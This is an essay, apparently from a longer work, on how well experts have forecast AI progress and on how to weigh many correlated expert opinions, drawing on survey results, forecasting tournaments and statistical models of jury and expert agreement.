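Political experts are in a similar position to researchers who forecast when human-level AI will arrive. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed completely about where the Cold War was heading. He collected testable political and economic predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. As the columnist Tim Harford recounts in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, Tetlock reported in 2005 that the experts had been no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Their extensive knowledge of their subjects had not made them good forecasters.

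The comparison may be too harsh on AI researchers. Progress in AI depends heavily on computing power, which has grown fairly steadily, while an analyst predicting the fall of a government has no comparable trend to use. Tetlock also later identified superforecasters, who do much better than chance. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the latest AI Impacts respondents were looking 18 years ahead, more than 20 times as far as the superforecasters. And according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, people who forecast very well in one field do not necessarily do so in another.

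### Early predictions of human-level AI

In a study first published in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for signs of expertise in predictions about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed.

The comparison was a search for any sign that expertise affected the answers, not a test of accuracy, since many of the dates had not yet passed. One would expect experts to name different dates from laypeople if they had known something relevant that laypeople did not, and newer predictions to differ from the failed ones if the field had learned from its failures.

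The result is discouraging, but it does not show that the experts knew nothing. Laypeople may have taken their dates from experts, which would make the two groups look alike even if the experts were well informed. As Sarma and colleagues point out, most of the early predictions were also informal remarks about a vaguely defined target. The people who made them may not have given them much thought. Surveys that ask everyone about the same precisely worded events should give a better test.

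### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts first used its list of 32 milestones in 2016, when it asked 352 researchers to predict when AI would reach each one. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk*, 2023) compared their median dates with what had happened since. At first he judged the forecasts "just right", neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, because six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. The researchers had also given ranges that they thought 90% likely to contain the true date. Events had contradicted only one of these, the range for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which machines still could not do.

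He then looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. The table shows some of the answers.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Achieved, in Alexander's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
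| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

By 2023, nine of the milestones had happened, all sooner than respondents to the 2022 survey expected. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three had happened before the survey went out, including the poker milestone, which the typical respondent dated eight years too late.

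People who saw something AI had already achieved on the list may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. Alexander therefore looked separately at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts had put these milestones four to ten years away.

Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so very few could have learned from the earlier survey, but that does not explain why the later group did so much worse. Alexander suspects that the earlier group was lucky. Both groups may have answered with whatever number of years sounded reasonable: about three for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one and fifty for a very hard one. Someone who answers this way gives the same number whenever you ask, and is right only if you ask in the right year. Alexander also doubted that respondents had worked out their dates,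 because their answers were inconsistent when the questions were worded differently.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys allow a rough test of the suspicion that forecasters always place milestones the same number of years away. A forecaster who does this should name a date six years later in the second survey, while one who has learned nothing new should name the same date in both. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two, which partly supports the suspicion. However, real disappointment with some kinds of research could also have pushed dates later, and a few dates moved much earlier, including the Putnam milestone by 24 years and the proof of publishable new theorems by 29.

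Alexander calls his grading hard and subjective, and he counts two milestones as achieved when grading the 2016 answers but not when grading the 2022 answers. Without those two, four milestones would have come early in the 2016 comparison instead of six.

Checking forecasts before most of them fall due also makes forecasters look too pessimistic. Suppose someone predicts that each of twenty milestones will take ten years, and one then happens each year for twenty years. Her forecasts have almost no bias, but a critic who checks after five years will find five milestones that came at least five years early and none that came late. Checking the 2022 survey in 2023 had the same problem. The survey's earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have come later than expected.

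The number of extreme surprises is harder to excuse. If respondents' probabilities had been about right, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have come at a time they thought less than 10% likely, but eight did. Without the three that had already happened, there were still at least five out of 29. Most of those came with ChatGPT, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

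Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that the forecasts account for only 1% to 4% of the variation. He notes that this is still better than nothing.

The 2022 respondents' forecasts on mathematics look better in light of events since 2023. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so the result does not show that AI has met the Putnam milestone, but it makes 2027 look like a much better forecast than 2051. A fairer check of the 2016 survey will soon be possible, because nine of the milestones that Alexander counted as unmet in 2023 had a median date of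 2026, including assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 persuasion tournament asked more precise questions, and its participants spent months on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Three of these were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about the Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

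| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability on all four questions. Their probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters' on MATH, and about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times on the other three. By Bayes' theorem, these ratios measure how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If we treat them as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

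AI experts expected more progress in AI than superforecasters did and were more accurate, but this may reflect a tendency to be hopeful about their own subject rather than better knowledge of it. Experts in climate technology also expected more progress than superforecasters, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

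Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the groups' overall performance across all 38 questions as equal. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's third percentile. Knowledge and effort therefore improved the forecasts, though individual participants did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

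### More recent forecasts

Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, have also underestimated AI progress, even though the panel began in 2025, after several years of rapid advances. Late that year, they predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

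The result is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four best models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. That was an underestimate, but an error of three problems on one small test is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

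The panel's forecasts of METR's measurements followed the same pattern. In spring 2026 panellists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. The programming forecast concerned a small test, but the reader in the running example bases much of her own date on METR's measure.

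Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They raised this to about 75% using data up to July 2026. They were grading their own predictions, and the figure depends on how they average. The first assessment had already given 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. Progress was still slower than they had predicted by any of these figures.

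Leaders of AI companies have also been too optimistic, but how badly they did depends on how their predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists some of the most prominent public predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four were misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. But Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

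The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true half a year late is a miss if judged only by its deadline but a good forecast if judged by how late it was. The Ledger also selects loud predictions, which probably favours bold ones. The size of the error is more useful than the number of misses to someone deciding how to use a forecast.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

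All the clear results so far concern narrow tasks, mostly tests that a computer can mark. Forecasts of economic effects are mostly still open. For example, LEAP's median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to remain near 7% of new recruits at the largest technology companies until 2040. One famous exception is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better. The AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss because radiologists were not obsolete by 2021. Forecasts of general human-level AI can't be checked yet, except those that named a year that has already passed.

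There is little evidence of a connection between experts' short-term and long-term forecasts, though some connection would be reasonable to expect. Someone who underestimates how fast AI learns mathematics and programming may also underestimate how fast it will learn everything else.

The institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of the long-term future. This was a weak test, because participants differed little in accuracy, only some of the questions concerned AI, and the long-term estimates were about risk rather than AI timelines. But the result does not support the idea that we can find the best long-range forecasters by looking for the best short-range ones.

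Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The community's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by an average of 1.25 points on all the questions and 0.88 points on those about AI. So Metaculus users have some skill at predicting AI over months or a few years, though less than on other subjects. Their forecasts of when general AI will arrive have been much less impressive. After GPT-3 they made the date about 20 years earlier, then moved it about 15 years later for no obvious reason, and in 2022 moved it earlier again. Whatever the true date is, some of those forecasts must have been wrong by a decade or more.

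Forecasters can be right about the causes of progress and still get the date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model that treated growing computing power as the main driver of AI progress, which it has been. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the model's assumptions were right, but its predicted date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

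It helps to divide a long forecast into two parts:

date of human-level AI = date of the benchmark result + time from that result to human-level AI

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2024 an expert expects AI to pass a hard programming test in 2030 and to do most knowledge work 12 years later, in 2042. AI then passes the test in 2026. The expert could revise the forecast in at least three ways.

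| What the early result means | Time still to go | New date |
|---|---|---|
| He was wrong only about the test | 12 years | 2038 |
| Everything is going three times as fast as he thought | 4 years | 2030 |
| The test was easier than it looked, and the rest is as far off as before | 16 years | 2042 |

Which row is correct depends on how closely success at programming tests is connected with success at other work, so his mistake about the test doesn't settle the question. The reader with the benchmark charts has to judge the same connection, and an expert who forecast benchmark results badly may still judge it well. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that surpasses people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. They also see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more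 for predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Correcting a known bias

An expert whose forecasts are all wrong can still be worth listening to. Suppose two experts have predicted how many years each of four achievements would take. The numbers are again invented.

| | Actual years | Expert A's forecast | Expert B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First achievement | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second achievement | 3 | 6 | 1 |
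| Third achievement | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Fourth achievement | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Average size of error | | 4 | 2 |

B looks better. B's errors are half as large and cancel out, since the average forecast and the average result are both four years. But A always names exactly twice the true figure. Someone who notices this can halve A's forecasts and get every date right, whereas no simple adjustment would do the same for B. A's opinion is the better evidence because it varies with the truth. In statistical terms:

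average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Subtracting a known average error removes the first term but leaves the second, which measures how much the errors vary between forecasts. Real forecasters resemble both A and B. The tournament's participants were too pessimistic on all four AI questions, as A would have been. The AI Impacts respondents of 2022 were also too pessimistic, but they got the order of the milestones wrong too, and shifting all their dates by the same amount would not correct that.

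A's forecasts have been four years too long on average, so someone might correct them by subtracting four years instead of halving the wait. For the four achievements, this leaves an average error of only 1.5 years, and if A's record were less regular, it would be hard to tell which rule was better. But the two rules give very different dates for long forecasts. If A says in 2026 that machines will do most knowledge work in 2042, halving the wait gives 2034 and subtracting four years gives 2038.

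A correction also assumes that the bias will last, and the history of AI forecasts gives little reason to be confident that it will. For decades, the best-known mistakes were predicted dates that were too early. Adding some years to every expert's date in the 2016 survey to correct for this would have made the forecasts worse on average, by Alexander's first count, because they already erred equally in both directions. A check of the 2022 survey a year later would have suggested subtracting years instead. Doing that to the forecast in *AI 2027*, which was already too early, would have made it even earlier.

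Forecasters also learn from their errors. The LEAP panellists gave 2050 as their median date for AGI in spring 2026, after GPT-5.2 had passed their programming forecast. Some of them had probably already chosen earlier dates for that reason, and a reader who made the date earlier still would be correcting the same mistake twice. Alexander warns more generally that people who think forecasts come too late and people who think they come too early each believe that only the other side is biased. Many forecasters have already tried to allow for their own biases, so a reader who adjusts their answers on a hunch is replacing hundreds of considered guesses with a hasty one.

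A scored record is better than a hunch, and a reader can apply it in part. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that A's forecasts are still twice too long and a 40% chance that they are now unbiased, she should expect a 16-year forecast to take about 11 years:

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 16 = 11.2

That would give 2037. The 60% is the difficult part, because it has to allow for how the question writers chose their questions. The institute wants to score its panel within a few years, so it needs questions that can be settled by then. Many of these concern benchmarks that AI companies are already trying to improve on. Progress on those benchmarks is likely to be faster than progress on work that nobody has turned into a test, and forecasters who underestimate benchmark progress may not underestimate progress elsewhere.

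This matters especially for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task. Its date is therefore the date of the last task:

date of HLMI = the latest of the dates for all the separate tasks

Suppose an expert in 2026 expects machines to master programming by 2032 and surgery by 2042. If progress in programming has taken half as long as he predicted, the corrected date for programming is 2029. HLMI also requires surgery, so its date is still 2042, and his record on programming tests gives no reason to change it unless he has made the same mistake about surgery.

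## How much more many experts tell us than one

One expert's forecast of a distant date is weak evidence, but AI Impacts has collected thousands of them. If each contains a little information, together they might contain a lot. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives conditions under which the majority of a large enough group is almost never wrong. AI forecasters don't meet those conditions, and the value of a large survey depends on how far they fall short.

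### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. A jury does this when it decides whether a defendant is guilty, and forecasters could do it by voting on whether HLMI will arrive by 2042. Condorcet's theorem about such votes makes two assumptions.

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
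- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether any other voter is right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters, n, and approaches 1. For an odd number of voters it is

P(majority right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 62% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with three voters, 89% with 25 and 99% with 101.

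Researchers who were each right 62% of the time could therefore determine the date of HLMI with near certainty by voting on whether it would arrive by each successive year. Nobody thinks a survey can do that, so at least one assumption must be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, and suggests that if a theorem implies they are, that may be an argument against the theorem's assumptions.

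Survey respondents who fill in the form alone can still be right or wrong together if the same things influence them, so answering alone is not enough to satisfy the independence assumption. The entry lists such influences as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared distractions such as noise or heat. If one voter turns out to be right, the shared evidence was probably good, so the others are more likely to be right too.

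### When everyone has the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, adapted the theorem to this situation. They contrast a jury whose members have each seen the crime scene from a different angle with one whose members have all heard the same testimony in court. Condorcet's theorem suits the eyewitnesses, whose votes depend on the truth by separate routes:

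truth → each juror's vote

In the courtroom, every route passes through the testimony:

truth → shared evidence → each juror's vote

In that case, the votes are independent only for someone who knows the evidence. Suppose an observer knows the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. She should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, she would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the ten mistakes.

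Dietrich and List think that most real juries and many expert panels resemble the courtroom. AI researchers do too, at least for the large part of their evidence that comes from published papers and public charts. They need not all have read the same papers. In an earlier draft, Dietrich and List (2002) define the shared evidence as the pool from which each juror's information comes, and a juror may have missed some of it. For a forecast, the diagram needs one more step:

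date ← present state of technology → shared evidence → each expert's forecast

The evidence could then mislead experts by giving a false picture of today's technology. It could also give an accurate picture but still suggest the wrong date, if a war or a new idea later changes the pace of progress.

Dietrich and List's standard for reading evidence well is an ideal interpreter, who does not know the truth but draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. Evidence is misleading if even this interpreter would get the answer wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal interpreter. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal interpreter approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence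 is not misleading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence misleads one time in five, and that each expert reads it correctly 70% of the time. An expert can be right by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

For a group, the 0.7 becomes the probability that a majority reads the evidence correctly, and the 0.3 the probability that a majority misreads it. The table compares such groups with groups of independent experts who are also each right 62% of the time.

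| Number of experts | Majority right, independent experts | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% |
| 101 | 99% | just under 80% |
| Limit for a very large group | 100% | 80% |

Three experts who share their evidence are almost as good as three independent ones. But 25 experts who share their evidence are within about one percentage point of the limit, so adding thousands more would hardly help.

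When the evidence misleads, a large group is less likely to be right than a single expert. One expert has a 30% chance of being right by mistake, while a majority of 11 has only an 8% chance. The AI Impacts survey of summer 2022, which dated several of ChatGPT's abilities years too late, may be an example. If the evidence that summer pointed to later dates, asking ten times as many researchers would only have made the wrong answer more likely.

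Because of the same limit, no number of experts who had read the same published case could raise the reader's probability for H (most knowledge work by 2035) above 0.53 in the earlier example. The table shows how that probability changes as more of them say yes, if they judge the case independently.

| Experts who all say yes | Her correct probability for H | Her probability if she treats them as independent evidence |
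|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.53 | more than 0.99 |

Dietrich and List conclude that if a court requires 95% confidence to convict, and evidence that points to guilt justifies only 90%, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough. In a very large jury, the size of the majority hardly matters. If each juror reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time, a 70–30 split supports the verdict as strongly as unanimity, because it is the split one would expect.

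### What more respondents can improve

A large survey can therefore improve our reading of the shared evidence, but it cannot add to that evidence. It may still help the reader with the benchmark charts a good deal. If she reads the evidence only as well as each expert in the example, she is right 62% of the time on her own and could be right almost 80% of the time by following their majority. If she already reads it as well as possible, the survey adds nothing, just as a single opinion adds nothing for someone who fully understands the argument behind it.

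Better evidence raises the limit on how accurate a large group can be. Suppose a new kind of measurement cuts the chance that the evidence is misleading from 20% to 15%. The limit for a large group then rises from 80% to 85%, while a single expert's accuracy rises only from 62% to 64%, because he still often misreads the evidence. So 25 researchers questioned in autumn 2026, with newer evidence, might give a better answer than the 1,580 who answered in December 2024.

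A respondent with private evidence also adds to the total evidence behind a survey's answers. Twenty employees who have seen unreleased models could in principle tell us more than another thousand academics, but a simple count of votes would give their answers no extra weight.

A large survey may also not improve our reading of the evidence. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read any body of evidence correctly, even a confusing one. But if most experts misread a particular body of evidence, a larger group is more likely to settle on the wrong reading. The 2023 survey gives some reason for concern. The two formats of its HLMI question produced dates 17 years apart, although both groups of respondents had the same evidence available, so at least one date was not the best reading of that evidence.

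### How many independent experts a survey is worth

Forecasters usually give dates and probabilities instead of voting, so it is more useful to ask how far off their average is likely to be. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If J experts are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, then

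equivalent number of independent experts = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0 means the experts' errors don't tend to rise and fall together, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

The formula follows from dividing each expert's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of the expert's own. If each error has variance σ², the shared part has variance ρσ² and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the individual part:

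variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / J

The average of n independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

| Correlation of errors | Value of 10 experts | Value of 100 experts | Value of 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
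| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The last column uses the number of people who took part in the 2023 survey. Together they would be worth about 10 independent experts if the correlation ρ were 0.1, and fewer than two if it were 0.6. No group, however large, can be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

These correlations are only illustrations. Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, and nobody can calculate the errors in forecasts of HLMI until it arrives. Even then, we would have only one error per person, all about the same event, and measuring a correlation takes errors about many events. We can't infer ρ from the spread of the answers either, because a shared error that makes everyone's date ten years too late leaves the dates just as far apart.

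Even a small correlation between forecasters' errors can make their average much less accurate. If 900 forecasters are each typically off by about 30 years, as in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.1 means that their average is typically off by about 9.5 years, instead of the one year expected if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, it is typically off by about 23 years.

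In the example where the evidence misleads one time in five, the correlation between one expert being right and another being right is also small, only about 0.11. At that correlation, a crowd of any size is worth at most about nine independent experts. The majority of nine independent experts, each right 62% of the time, would be right 77% of the time. That is close to the 80% limit, although the formula that gives the figure of nine is meant for averages, not votes.

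### Why experts agree

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace the agreement between experts to the information they use and how they use it. In their model, an expert combines several cues, meaning pieces of information such as medical test results, and gives each one a weight:

opinion = weight 1 × cue 1 + weight 2 × cue 2 + … + random error

Two experts' opinions are more alike when the cues they use are correlated, when they give those cues similar weights, and when their opinions contain little random error. These conditions are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu quote earlier writers who observed that experts usually see the same data, have similar training, use similar statistical methods and discuss their views openly.

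In most realistic cases, the correlation between the cues matters more than how similarly forecasters weight them. Suppose one forecaster looks only at benchmark scores and another only at investment in data centres. They share no cues, but if the two cues have a correlation of 0.5, so will the forecasts, apart from random error. If each forecaster instead averages two cues of their own, and all four cues have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the forecasts rises to 0.67. AI forecasters who consult different charts may therefore be less independent than they seem, since computing power, investment and benchmark scores have risen together.

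Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of players from four or five statistics without knowing the players' names. The experts' opinions had an average correlation of 0.88 in the group whose statistics had an average correlation of 0.74, and 0.61 in the group whose statistics had a correlation of 0.27. The groups were tiny, but the model had correctly predicted which groups' opinions would be more closely correlated.

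Other studies have found similar levels of agreement. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages of advertising it would sell in a year, the average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) write in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* that probability estimates from different forecasters are usually correlated as well.

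These figures don't belong in the formula for the equivalent number of experts, because they are correlations between judgments, whereas ρ is a correlation between errors. Good experts agree partly because they are all responding to the truth. Two perfect doctors, for example, would agree about every patient, so the correlation between their judgments would be 1, even though they would make no errors.

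But accuracy probably does not explain all the agreement. In the baseball study, the average correlation between an expert's estimates and the players' actual values was 0.66. If the experts' errors had been unrelated, the correlation between two experts' estimates would have been about 0.44 (0.66 × 0.66). The group averages of 0.61 to 0.88 were all higher, which suggests that the experts also made some of the same mistakes.

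Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured dependence more directly, using 40 expert panels whose answers could later be checked against the true values. He points out that experts' forecasts are correlated whatever the experts know, because all forecasts of a volcanic eruption in cubic metres will be large and all forecasts of the dome's weekly growth in metres will be small. He therefore recorded where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. By this measure, the average correlation between experts was 0.39.

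With a ρ of 0.39, the 2,778 survey respondents would be worth about 2.6 independent experts. But Cooke's measure is not quite the same as the ρ in the formula, and his panels worked in other fields. His result makes a high correlation for AI timelines more plausible, but it doesn't establish the correlation's value.

### Finding forecasters who make different mistakes

If most of the correlation comes from shared information, the best way to reduce it is to consult people who have different information. People with different job titles may still have the same information. When LEAP asked about METR's measure in spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public gave almost the same median answer, perhaps because they all started from the current figure.

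The 2022 persuasion tournament offers more direct evidence. Its experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction on all four AI questions and both climate technologies, so a superforecaster's opinion would have done little to correct an expert's mistake about the direction of progress. However, these are only a few questions, and the participants had read each other's arguments.

People who see evidence that rarely appears in AI papers are more likely to add new information than additional AI researchers are. Staff at AI companies know about unreleased models. Engineers who install warehouse robots know how often the robots fail, and historians of technology know how long earlier inventions took to replace workers. All of them may still share mistakes with AI researchers, since they read the same news, and we would need many forecasts with known outcomes to find out.

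Another possibility is to combine forecasters with opposite biases. LEAP's panellists have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, while the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated it, so an average of the two views might be closer to the truth than either one. But the two groups forecast different things, and neither bias is certain to last.

Independent opinions are useful only if the people who hold them know something about the subject. Someone who picks years at random makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. Broomell and Budescu accept this. In their model, random error lowers the correlation between experts without adding any information, and they say no reasonable person would seek out unreliable advisers just because their opinions are uncorrelated. But they also cite work by Robin Hogarth showing that the most accurate remaining expert is not always the best one to add, because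 a less accurate expert may do more to reduce the correlation within the group.

An invented example shows how much accuracy is worth giving up. The first forecaster's date is typically off by 10 years. The table shows the typical error of a simple average of that date and a second forecaster's, assuming that neither forecaster tends to be early or late.

| Second forecaster | Typical error alone | Correlation with the first forecaster's errors | Typical error of the average |
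|---|---|---|---|
| A similar expert | 10 years | 0.6 | 8.9 years |
| An equally good outsider | 10 years | 0 | 7.1 years |
| A weaker outsider | 15 years | 0 | 9.0 years |
| A much weaker outsider | 20 years | 0 | 11.2 years |

An outsider whose errors are 50% larger than an expert's is about as useful as a typical second expert. If the outsider's errors are twice as large, averaging the outsider's date with the first expert's is less accurate than using the first expert's alone, unless the outsider's date gets much less weight.

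Studies in other fields suggest that experts' competence matters more than their number. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, which examined how well people judge correlations between quantities, found that adding experts improved the average with diminishing returns. The largest improvement came from keeping only those who did particularly well. Cooke advises people to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". In his 40 panels, the average error was more than 23,000 times the true value when he averaged the experts' central estimates, but 6.3 times when he used the expert in each panel whose stated ranges were most accurate. A few very large errors account for much of this difference. He also judged the experts on the same questions he used to choose them, which exaggerates the benefit of choosing.

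Choosing better experts is harder for AI timelines, because nobody has a record of accurate long-range forecasts, and good short-range forecasters have not turned out to hold distinctive long-range views. Readers cannot tell whether an outsider's date for HLMI is typically off by 10 years or 20.

People outside AI can still contribute useful knowledge. A surgeon who has never studied AI may be a poor judge of when machines will outdo people at every task, but can explain which parts of an operation depend on touch and what happens when a patient's anatomy is unusual. If AI researchers hear this before they make their forecasts, they can use what the surgeon knows without including a poor forecast in the average.

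## Combining opinions when experts rely on one another

A reader who consults several experts has to turn their forecasts into one. Suppose she starts at even odds on H, the claim that machines will be able to do most knowledge work by 2035, and two experts each tell her 70%. If they have the same evidence and both have read it correctly, she should also say 70%, because the second expert tells her nothing that she did not learn from the first. If their evidence is completely independent, she should go higher. Each expert's evidence then favours H by 7 to 3, and she can multiply the two ratios:

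7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

Odds of 49 to 9 amount to a probability of 84%.

Someone combining forecasts cannot tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in either case, so any rule that uses only their forecasts has to assume something about the evidence behind them.

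### Five ways for two experts to say 70%

The table gives the right conclusion for five ways the same pair of answers could have come about. The numbers are invented, and the reader starts at even odds in every case.

| How the experts reached 70% | What the reader should conclude |
|---|---|
| They have the same evidence and read it correctly | 70% |
| They have the same evidence, but each may have misread it | 76% |
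| Shared evidence supports 60%, and each also has independent evidence for H | 78% |
| All their evidence is independent | 84% |
| Shared evidence supports 80%, and each also has independent evidence against H | 58% |

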